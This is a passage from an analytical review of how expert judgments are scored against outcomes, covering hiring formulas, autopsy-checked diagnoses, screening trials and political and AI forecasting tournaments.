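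Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used random weights to study hiring. Psychologists at a consulting firm had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company and a food retailer. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and motivation, and then combined these into an overall rating. The outcome was a supervisor's rating of job performance.

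Yu and Kuncel replaced only the last step, the combination of the seven ratings. In one simulation, they applied the same random positive weights to every candidate. In the other, they drew new random weights for each candidate to imitate an assessor with no consistent policy. They ran each simulation 10,000 times.

| Candidates | Experts | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for all | Equal weights |
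|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services company (231) | .17 | .09 | .18 | .19 |
| Food retailer, 1980–88 (195) | .16 | .16 | .34 | .33 |
| Food retailer, 1989–99 (421) | .13 | .12 | .24 | .22 |

Fixed random weights, the same for every case, beat the experts in 77% of the runs at the financial services company and in every run at the food retailer. Small differences in the table mean little, because some of the paper's averages don't fit its counts of the runs each method won. For example, equal weights beat fixed random weights in about two-thirds of the runs at the retailer but have a slightly lower average. The gap between the experts and fixed weights at the retailer is much too large for this mismatch to matter.

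But some of the experts' inconsistency must be disagreement between assessors about what matters or how strictly to rate, because between 23 and 30 assessors worked on each group of candidates. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per assessor to separate this disagreement from each assessor's own inconsistency.

### Pooled estimates

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged lens-model statistics over 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments in all.

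| Tasks | Judges (r) | Copies (G × R_e) | G | R_e | R_s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 259 | .55 | .64 | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 |
| 200 with novices | .56 | .67 | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 |
| 27 with experts | .49 | .51 | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 |

The copies' overall lead of .09 mostly reflects results from novices in laboratories. Laboratory experiments make up 208 of the 259 tasks, and in many of them the researchers generated the data so that the cues contained all the useful information. Copies of experts led by only .01 or .02, and even that may be too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the copies' accuracy from G and R_e and did not test them on new cases. Experts and their copies therefore look nearly tied, which was also a common result in the head-to-head studies of professionals and rules.

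The experts came close to their copies because they had more knowledge that the weighted cues did not capture. C was also higher when judges had to find the cue values themselves (.13) than when researchers supplied them (.03). This suggests that judges who gather their own information pick up things that researchers do not record.

These figures come from a working paper. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers 31 studies, criticizes earlier reviews for not correcting for problems such as measurement error. These problems may have distorted the reviews' estimates of how much judges' accuracy varies between studies, and why.

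### Broken legs

Meehl's filmgoer with the broken leg is the standard example of knowledge that belongs in C. A formula based on the man's habits might give him a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a friend who knows about the leg would be right to ignore the formula. Defenders of expert judgment in hiring argue that skilled assessors notice similar facts about candidates.

Yu and Kuncel accept that an expert who spots such a fact should beat the formula on that case. They reply that these facts are rare by definition and that people see them too often, partly because a red flag makes a compelling story.

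Whether an expert who can override a formula (depart from its prediction) is more accurate than the formula depends on how many unjustified overrides she makes for each justified one. Suppose that a formula predicts that all of 1,000 regular filmgoers will go out on Friday. Ten of them have broken legs and stay at home, and 90% of the other 990 go, so the formula is right 891 times. An expert who overrides it only for those ten is right 901 times. If she also overrides it for 50 people with a cold or a bad mood, who in fact go as often as anyone else, she is right about 5 of them, while the formula is right about 45, and her total falls to 861. She can make about 12 unjustified overrides before the formula becomes more accurate than she is. The more accurate the formula is, the more correct predictions she loses, on average, with each unjustified override.

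The results from the food retailer support the reply. The psychologists barely beat weights that changed at random, and they should have beaten them clearly if they had good reasons for changing their own weights from one candidate to the next. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook on this research, adds that experts do worse than the formula even when they can see its result, apparently because they trust their own judgment too much, though it gives no figures. People can also make too much of a formula's obvious mistakes. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's simple rule for diagnosing psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although he knew of no clinician who had done better than the rule.

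An organization can keep some of the expert's extra knowledge without letting her override the formula freely. One option Yu and Kuncel list is to add her overall rating to the formula as another cue with a fixed weight. This limits the damage from her false alarms, but also the benefit when she has seen a real broken leg, meaning a decisive fact that the formula omits.

Lens-model studies are too small to show how often experts are right when a rare fact matters. In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, each judge made 88 judgments on average. A fact that matters in one case in a hundred would come up about once per judge, and in most laboratory tasks it could not come up at all.

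## Diagnoses checked against autopsy, biopsy and follow-up

A diagnosis is a claim about a patient's present condition, such as that their chest pain comes from a torn aorta. The doctor usually has to make it before anyone can look, and the evidence that settles it comes later, from a biopsy, an operation, months of follow-up or an autopsy. Researchers score the diagnosis against the test or follow-up they take as the truth, which they call the reference standard.

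Deaths and college grades are recorded for nearly everyone, but a disease is found only if it causes symptoms or someone looks for it, and whether anyone looks often depends on the diagnosis. Surgeons don't operate on people who seem healthy. Most patients whom a doctor has reassured go home, and if the doctor was wrong, the researcher may never find out.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Studies of diagnosis usually report two scores. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the doctor diagnoses with it. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the doctor judges not to have it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and a doctor diagnoses it in 70 of them and in 45 of the other 900, her sensitivity is 70% and her specificity is 95%.

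Sensitivity is easy to raise if specificity is allowed to fall, and vice versa. A doctor who diagnoses the disease in everyone has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Smaller differences in threshold, like those between clinicians and diagnostic rules, also raise one score and lower the other. A comparison of two doctors on sensitivity alone may therefore show only that one of them diagnoses the disease more readily.

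### Missed diagnoses found at autopsy

Pathologists have long compared treating doctors' diagnoses with autopsy findings. Most recent studies classify the differences using a scheme that Lee Goldman and his colleagues introduced in 1983. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* (Wittschieber, Klauschen and colleagues, 2012) applied the version below to autopsies in Berlin.

| Class | What the doctors missed |
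|---|---|
| I | A major diagnosis related to the cause of death; treatment could have prolonged life |
| II | A major diagnosis related to the cause of death; treatment would not have prolonged life |
| III | A minor diagnosis, unrelated to the cause of death, that needed treatment or would eventually have mattered |
| IV | A minor diagnosis that doctors could not have made during life |
| V | Nothing |
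| VI | Impossible to classify |

Mistaking a torn aorta for a heart attack is a typical class I error, and mistaking widespread liver cancer for alcoholic liver disease is a typical class II error. The distinction depends on what treatment would have achieved, which an autopsy can't show. In Berlin, two pathologists classified the errors and took disagreements to a senior colleague, so the reference standard includes an expert judgment that nobody can check.

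Goldman's original study covered 100 autopsies from each of three decades at a Boston teaching hospital. *The Vanishing Nonforensic Autopsy* (Shojania and Burton, 2008) reports that in every decade about 10% revealed a class I error and another 12% a class II error. Diagnosis appears not to have improved over those thirty years, despite much better medical tests.

In 2003 Kaveh Shojania and three colleagues, including Goldman, pooled 53 series of autopsies from a forty-year period. The median series had major errors (classes I and II together) in 23.5% of autopsies and class I errors in 9%. Major error rates ranged from 4% to 50% across the series. After adjusting for the kind of patient, the country and the share of deaths that led to an autopsy, they estimated that major errors had fallen by about 19% per decade and class I errors by about 33%. The confidence intervals were wide (2% to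 34% for major errors), so the size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction.

*Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, another meta-analysis, however, found little change in the overall discrepancy rate since the 1960s. One possible explanation is that doctors now request far fewer autopsies and may reserve them for puzzling cases, which would keep the raw error rate high even if diagnosis improved.

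In one of the larger single series, Wittschieber and his team randomly selected 1,800 of the 3,299 adult autopsies performed at the Charité hospital in Berlin in 1988, 1993, 1998, 2003 and 2008. Class I errors fell from 25.8% of autopsies in 1988 to 10.7% in 2008, while class III errors rose from 13.7% to 27%. Across the five years, about half of the autopsies revealed no discrepancy. The share of patients who had died in intensive care rose from about a quarter to two-thirds over the same period. Such patients undergo many more tests, so better diagnosis may explain only part of the fall in class I errors.

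Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong (2026), in *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, found 51 major errors in a South African hospital and reported an error rate of 19.1%, close to the international average. They calculated the rate from all 267 autopsies in the period, including those they had excluded for incomplete records. Excluded cases could not count as errors, so the rate among usable cases must be higher.

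Shojania and Burton point out that the autopsy literature covers missed diagnoses but not overdiagnosis or delay. The studies they reviewed recorded no error if the doctors had considered the right diagnosis at any point.

### Who gets an autopsy

Doctors in most Western hospitals now request an autopsy for fewer than one death in ten. Outside forensic cases, the patient or the family must usually consent. Both the decision to request an autopsy and the decision to consent can make autopsied patients unlike other patients who die.

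In *An Analysis of 60 Years of Autopsy Data from Zhejiang University*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2014) counted a misdiagnosis when none of the doctors' first three diagnoses matched the autopsy. The misdiagnosis rate stayed between 31% and 43% in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, then rose to 74% in the 2000s. Most autopsies in that last decade followed a dispute between the family and the medical staff, and many of the patients had died suddenly, so the 74% can't be used to estimate how often doctors in Hangzhou, China, were wrong.

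Doctors often make a similar argument about ordinary hospitals, saying that high error rates are to be expected because they request autopsies for the cases that puzzled them. Shojania (2004), in *Autopsy Revelation*, replies that doctors select poorly, since in prospective studies they had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would produce a surprise. He also uses the share of deaths that lead to an autopsy as a measure of selection. If doctors selected well, hospitals that autopsy nearly everyone should find far fewer errors per autopsy than hospitals that autopsy a few.

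The 2003 review found only what it considered a modest relationship between autopsy rate and error rate. Yet it estimates that an American hospital would find major errors in 8.4% of autopsies if it examined every death and in 24.4% if it examined 5% of them. The estimates for class I errors are closer, at 4.1% and 6.7%. Selection therefore seems to matter a good deal for major errors as a whole, whether doctors or families choose which deaths are examined.

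Even with selection, the unexamined deaths can't safely be ignored. If that hospital had 1,000 deaths, examining 50 of them would find about 12 major errors, while examining all of them would find about 84. With only the 50 examinations, the doctors would never learn of the other 72 errors.

In a meta-analysis, *Clinical vs. autopsy diagnostic discrepancies in the intensive care unit*, Marcoen, Blot and colleagues (2024) pooled 42 studies with 6,305 autopsies and found class I errors in 6.5% and major errors in 19.3%. Units that autopsied a larger share of their deaths had lower error rates per autopsy. Marcoen and colleagues conclude that higher autopsy rates do not reveal more major errors and that doctors should choose which cases to autopsy. But a unit with a lower error rate per autopsy can still find more errors if it autopsies more of its deaths. Shojania, Burton and colleagues (2005),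 in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, cite three units that autopsied 8%, 53% and 93% of their deaths and found important missed diagnoses in 39%, 32% and 26% of the autopsies. Per 100 deaths, that is about 3, 17 and 24 patients with an important missed diagnosis.

Other units fit Marcoen's conclusion better. Moreno, Perelló and colleagues (2015), in *Factors associated with misdiagnosis*, report major errors in 30% of autopsies from a Spanish unit that examined 14% of its deaths. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* reports them in about 10% of autopsies from a unit that examined 53%. Both units therefore had 4 or 5 known major errors per 100 deaths. Comparing these hospitals can't settle the question, because they differ in much besides their autopsy policies. A hospital could settle it by autopsying a random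 sample of deaths in addition to those its doctors request.

### When the diagnosis decides who is checked

Verification bias arises when the judgment being tested affects which cases researchers check. Suppose a doctor examines 1,000 patients and calls 100 of them ill. All 100 have a biopsy, which confirms the disease in 80. She calls the other 900 healthy, and only 90 of them have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 9.

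A researcher who uses only the patients with biopsies counts 89 ill patients, of whom the doctor identified 80. The doctor's sensitivity therefore appears to be 80/89, or about 90%. But the 9 missed cases came from biopsies of only 90 of the 900 patients she had reassured. If the disease is as common in the other 810, she missed 90 cases and 170 patients were ill. Her sensitivity is then 80/170, or about 47%.

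| | Biopsied patients only | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, and called ill | 80 | 80 |
| Ill, but called healthy | 9 | 90 |
| Healthy, but called ill | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy, and called healthy | 81 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 47% |
| Specificity | 80% | 98% |

The bias makes specificity look too low because most of the healthy patients the doctor correctly reassured never had a biopsy and so aren't counted. She misses more than half of the disease and rarely raises a false alarm, but a researcher who saw only the biopsied patients would conclude that she catches nearly all of it and raises many false alarms.

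Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It works because, even when only some patients are biopsied, the disease rate among those biopsied still reflects the rate among all patients who received the same call from the doctor. The researcher estimates that rate for each call, applies it to everyone who received the call, and calculates sensitivity and specificity from the completed table.

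The correction assumes that, among patients who received the same call, the chance of a biopsy does not depend on whether the patient is ill, once the researcher has allowed for the facts on record. If older patients or those with a cough had more biopsies, the researcher can make the correction separately within each group. The correction fails when biopsies depend on something unrecorded. Suppose the doctor chose the 90 patients for biopsy because they looked slightly unwell, and 2% of the other 810 have the disease. Then she missed about 25 patients, and her sensitivity is about 76%. If instead the frailest patients declined the biopsy and 20% of the unchecked patients are ill, her sensitivity is about 32%. The biopsy results are identical in all of these versions, so the researcher cannot tell from them which is true.

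Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure is imprecise because it rests on 9 positive biopsies out of 90. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18%, so the sensitivity could be between a third and nearly two-thirds.

Shojania and colleagues found the same problem in real records of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Doctors at one American hospital had diagnosed 77 cases during life, and autopsies revealed 6 more, for an apparent sensitivity of 77/83, or 93%. But pathologists had autopsied only 14% of the patients who died. If missed cases were equally common among the other deaths, there would be about 43 missed cases in all (6/0.14), and the sensitivity would be 77/120, or 64%.

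They thought 43 missed cases was too many, since doctors might have chosen somewhat more doubtful cases for autopsy. From the 2003 review they estimated that a hospital like this one would find major errors in 26% of autopsies at its actual autopsy rate and in 10% if it autopsied every patient who died. They scaled the 43 down by 10/26, which left about 16 missed cases and a sensitivity of 77/93, or about 83%. This assumes that one disease follows the average pattern for all major errors, and they say that several such assumptions are speculative.

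For tuberculosis in San Francisco, the same method lowered the estimated sensitivity from 96% to 83%. The hospitals had not published their autopsy rates, and plausible rates gave corrected estimates from 42% to 91%. Shojania and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably measure diagnostic performance when hospitals autopsy fewer than 10% of deaths, as is now normal.

### When the diagnosis helps to decide the truth

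A diagnostic judgment can look more accurate than it is if it feeds into the reference standard, even when researchers check every patient. This problem, called incorporation bias, is common where no single test can establish the diagnosis and a panel of experts reads the whole file, including that judgment, to decide who was ill.

Suppose a worthless new test is positive for half of ill patients and half of healthy ones. A panel reviews 1,000 patients, half of them ill, and sees each patient's test result. In 600 cases the other evidence is clear, and the panel decides correctly. In the other 400 it can't tell, so it accepts the test result. The test agrees with the panel in 300 of the clear cases, by luck, and in all 400 of the unclear ones. Its sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 70%, instead of the true 50%. Hiding the test result from the panel would remove the bias, but the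 panel would then have to guess in the unclear cases or leave them undecided.

Autopsies are a much stronger standard because the pathologist examines tissue, but they are not fully independent of the diagnosis. At the Charité, the doctor who requests an autopsy writes the presumed chain of events leading to death on the form, so the pathologist starts with the doctor's opinion. Some causes of death also leave little trace. A heart attack produces visible changes only after four to six hours, according to *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy* (Kurz, Sido and colleagues, 2021), which found that diagnosis and autopsy disagreed in 26% of 1,112 deaths at another Berlin hospital. When the tissue shows no cause, a pathologist may have little to go on except the doctors' account. It is unclear how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. According to *The medical autopsy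 as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* (van den Tweel and Wittekind, 2015), nobody has measured the error rate of autopsies themselves.

Reviews of medical records are more prone to this problem. HealthDay's *Diagnostic Errors Common in Hospitalized Adults Who Die, Move to ICU* (2024) reported that Auerbach and colleagues examined the records of 2,428 patients who had died or moved to intensive care at 29 American academic hospitals, and found a diagnostic error in 23%. This method can include patients who never had an autopsy, including survivors. But the treating doctors wrote the records, which may contain no sign of a disease they never suspected.

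### Cancers found between screening rounds

Breast cancer screening produces many negative judgments that nobody can check by biopsy. When a radiologist sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram, the woman usually waits about two years for the next screening round. The radiologist's judgment is scored by whether the woman is diagnosed with cancer between the two rounds, often after noticing a lump. This is called an interval cancer.

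Where a health service records nearly all cancers, every woman with a clear mammogram gets the same follow-up, which largely avoids verification bias. But some interval cancers began after the mammogram or were invisible on it, so they are not the reader's mistakes. Other cancers were visible but grew too slowly to cause symptoms before the next round, and these never count against the reader. Interval cancers are therefore most useful for comparing two ways of reading in similar groups of women, because these errors should affect both groups about equally.

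The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard practice in much of Europe. In the other, software first rated the cancer risk. One radiologist then read most of the images, two read those with the highest risk ratings, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. The second group needed 44% fewer readings.

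The results for interval cancers appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators aimed to show that the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers. It had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its aim. No difference is well within that range, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The result still supports the new method, which required far less of the radiologists' time.

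The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screening-detected and interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 with no counterpart in the comparison group. Two radiologists might have found some of these at the next round, when they were larger, and others might never have been diagnosed without the AI.

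### Why overdiagnosis never resolves

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Some cancers grow very slowly or not at all, and some patients die of something else first. Unlike a false alarm, an overdiagnosed cancer is confirmed by biopsy, so every score in this section counts it as a success for the reader, although the patient gains nothing and may go through surgery, radiation and years of worry.

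No reference standard can identify an overdiagnosed patient. To know that a woman's tumor was harmless, her doctors would have to leave it untreated and see whether she died of another cause. But nearly all diagnosed women get treatment. If a treated woman lives for thirty years, the treatment may have saved her or she may never have needed it, and longer follow-up cannot show which.

Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis in groups by randomly assigning people to screening or no screening, then stopping the screening and following both groups. The number of cancers diagnosed in the unscreened group should catch up as hidden cancers cause symptoms, and any lasting excess in the screened group is overdiagnosis. The follow-up often has to last more than a decade, because early detection also produces an excess that fades slowly.

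MASAI's results can't yet separate early detection from overdiagnosis, but they allow a rough bound. If all 65 unmatched cancers were harmless, removing them would leave the AI group with 273 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, for a sensitivity of 77%. The AI group's lead over the two radiologists would shrink from about 7 percentage points to 3. If all 65 were dangerous cancers found early, the original lead would be real and valuable. Later screening rounds should narrow the range, since a cancer that AI merely found early should eventually turn up in the comparison group.

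### Physicians and language models scored on final diagnoses

In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used final diagnoses to compare a language model with physicians on 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and two experienced physicians read the same text from each patient's record at several points during the visit and listed the most likely diagnoses. Other physicians then compared the lists with the final diagnosis, without knowing who had written each one. At the first point, just after a nurse had assessed the patient, the model's list was exactly right or very close for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians.

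These were ordinary emergency patients with untidy records, which makes the test more realistic than an exam question. The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients. Answers were scored against the hospital's own diagnosis, so anyone who spotted a disease the hospital missed would be marked down for it. The later records also included the treating doctors' thinking, which helped shape that diagnosis. This probably raised everyone's score at the later points, but it matters less for the comparison because the model and the physicians read the same notes.

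Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft used a firmer standard in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They adapted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with an established diagnosis. The physician or model started from a short summary, asked questions and ordered tests, then gave a diagnosis. The best version of Microsoft's system, which coordinates several simulated doctors, was right in 85.5% of cases, while 21 practicing physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists working without search engines or colleagues, which they would normally consult for such cases.

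The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual and someone eventually solved them. They include no healthy patients and no patients whose illness was never diagnosed, so the 85.5% resembles a sensitivity for rare, confirmable diseases, and the study has no specificity. A tendency to suspect rare diseases would help on these 304 cases, but in an ordinary clinic, where most illness is minor, it would lead to needless tests.

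## Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Political forecasts are easier to check than diagnoses. Everyone can see whether a government lost an election, whatever an expert predicted, so verification bias is rarely a problem. Yet for a long time almost nobody scored these forecasts. Commentators like to use phrases such as "could well happen", which no event can contradict, and have little reason to be more exact. As Tetlock and Gardner explain in *How to see the future and know it when you see it*, people expect a famous pundit to beat ordinary forecasters, so a pundit who enters a contest against them has little to gain and a good chance of losing.

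### Two decades of experts' forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock started collecting experts' forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts, who included academics, government officials and journalists, analyzed politics or economics for a living. They answered questions inside and outside their own fields, so each was a specialist on some and an informed non-specialist on others.

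A typical question had three possible outcomes. *Expert Political Judgment* gives the example of whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant a 70% probability. Most questions covered the next one, three or five years, and the project ran for almost twenty years.

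Accounts differ on how many forecasts this produced. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives 82,361, while other accounts give about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts the probability of each outcome separately, since a third of it is about 27,450.

Tetlock's lowest benchmark was a dart-throwing chimp, which on average gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance. An expert can know a good deal and still score worse than the chimp. Suppose she always gives 80% to one outcome and 10% to each of the others, and the outcome she favors happens half the time. She does have information, since random picks would be right only a third of the time. But her average Brier score across the three outcomes is 0.253, which is worse than the 0.222 she would get by always giving each outcome one-third. If she had said 50%, 25% and 25%, she would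 have scored 0.208, better than the chimp.

This kind of overconfidence hurt many of Tetlock's experts. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened. According to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, the experts also expected too much change, specialists more so than non-specialists.

Specialists did about as well as informed non-specialists, and both did much better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing. Tetlock also compared all these forecasts with simple rules. Some rules predicted that each outcome would occur as often as it had in the past, and others that recent trends would continue. He found no field in which people clearly outperformed these rules, and formal statistical models did better than the rules.

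Popular accounts turned these results into the claim that experts are no better than chance. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that summary. The book showed that specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields and to beat past base rates on questions such as whether a leader would lose office, but it did not show that their forecasts were as bad as random guessing.

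The experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their credentials or politics did. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale between "hedgehogs" and "foxes", labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain events with one big idea, as a committed Marxist or free-marketeer might, while foxes draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were better calibrated and better at discrimination, though even they did not match the statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to build a persuasive case for whatever they already believed.

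### Excuses after failed forecasts

Experts whose forecasts failed seldom decided that their view of the world was wrong. They said that the event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Some said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating an enemy is safer than underestimating one.

Any of these excuses can be true. An expert who expected Canada to break up could fairly point out that Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence failed by about one percentage point. Tetlock complained that experts who turned out to be right rarely admitted that they had nearly been wrong.

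Tetlock tested experts' excuses for failed forecasts by asking some of them in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view was correct and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. Those answers imply how far an expert should change her mind. Suppose she is 80% sure of her view, and gives a reform a 20% chance of failing if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is. If the reform fails, her confidence should fall to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.12), or about 57%. When the outcome favored the rival view, experts usually changed their minds by much less than their own numbers required, and hedgehogs changed theirs least.

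Tetlock also rescored the forecasts as if some of the excuses were valid, for example by giving partial credit for events that had nearly happened. The hedgehogs' disadvantage shrank but did not disappear.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally covered events between a month and a year ahead, and the organizers tried to pick ones for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands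 of volunteers and ran experiments on them during the tournament.

The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probabilistic reasoning, and some to work in online teams while others worked alone. Random assignment can show that training or teamwork caused an improvement, which Tetlock's comparison of foxes and hedgehogs could not do because the two groups may differ in other ways. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy, and Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from training at 8% to 12%, which is a lot for a course of about an hour.

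The project also tested formulas for combining the volunteers' forecasts. This needed no random assignment, since the researchers could apply every formula to the same forecasts. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock listed an "extremizing algorithm" as one of the four main drivers of the project's success, along with training, interaction between forecasters and recruiting the right people. The algorithm averages the forecasts and then pushes the result away from 50%. For example, squaring the odds turns an average of 70% into about 84%. This adjustment is justified if the forecasters have different evidence, because someone who knew all of it would be more confident than any one of them. If they all have the same evidence, the result will be overconfident.

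After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers into elite teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas most would have fallen back toward the average if their scores had been luck. Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from events that would not as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Some of that lead came from working with better teammates, so it cannot all be credited to individual talent.

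### Whether subject knowledge helps

Most superforecasters were not specialists in the subjects they forecast, so their success raises the question of what specialist knowledge adds. Some of Tetlock's early questions had 25-year horizons, and he and his colleagues could score them in 2022. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked which of 21 countries and groups would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. His 1997 questions also covered 40 possible changes to national borders.

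Only 13 people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, of whom 4 and 11, respectively, counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation. They spent about a minute on each country, and the scale had no values between 0 and 10%. Nearly two-thirds of the answers were zero.

The proliferation specialists still did well, with an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the non-specialists. They also beat a rule that predicted the true base rate for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, while non-specialists were wrong 45% of the time.

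Specialists in borders and secession had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation experts have better science to draw on, since the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes.

The researchers also rescored the forecasts to allow for events that nearly happened. The proliferation specialists kept their lead when Iran counted as a nuclear power, and the border specialists still had no lead when Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan counted as having seceded.

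The proliferation result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within weeks. The statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The specialists may have understood proliferation better in general, or just been right about South Asia and North Korea.

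A larger and more recent test found no advantage for specialists overall. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 specialists and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The first four rows of the table give the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved. The last two rows give each group's median forecast.

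| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
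| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tons | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The specialists expected faster progress in both fields, and progress was fast in AI but slow in climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism about their own field as much as knowledge of it.

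Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose accuracy was at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, and perhaps slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it was no better than the trend rule.

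The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Specialists had more chance to beat a rule that always predicts no change on the questions about proliferation over 25 years, because three countries did change status.

The institute has also asked panels of experts and skilled forecasters to predict AI progress. A panel can forecast poorly because it misjudges what existing models can do or how fast they will improve. For example, if a panel's median forecast for next year's best score on a coding test is 15% when a model has already scored 30%, the panel has misjudged what existing models can do.

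### Language models against human forecasters

Language models now compete in forecasting contests. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes dataset questions about published series such as stock prices, and market questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. In late 2025 superforecasters still led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

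AI models seem to have caught up sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for current information. On market questions it also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no system had done before.

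The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the new systems have answered none of those questions. The institute adjusts each score for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the fall of 2026. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, raises further objections in *Not So Fast*. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better.

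Market questions have another problem, because ForecastBench shows the models the current market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the price's squared error, so a system that repeats the price gets an adjusted score of zero. *The copier line* (2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and results, found no forecaster that reliably beat the price. The superforecasters did slightly better than the price, but on only 57 resolved market questions, which count for half of their overall score.

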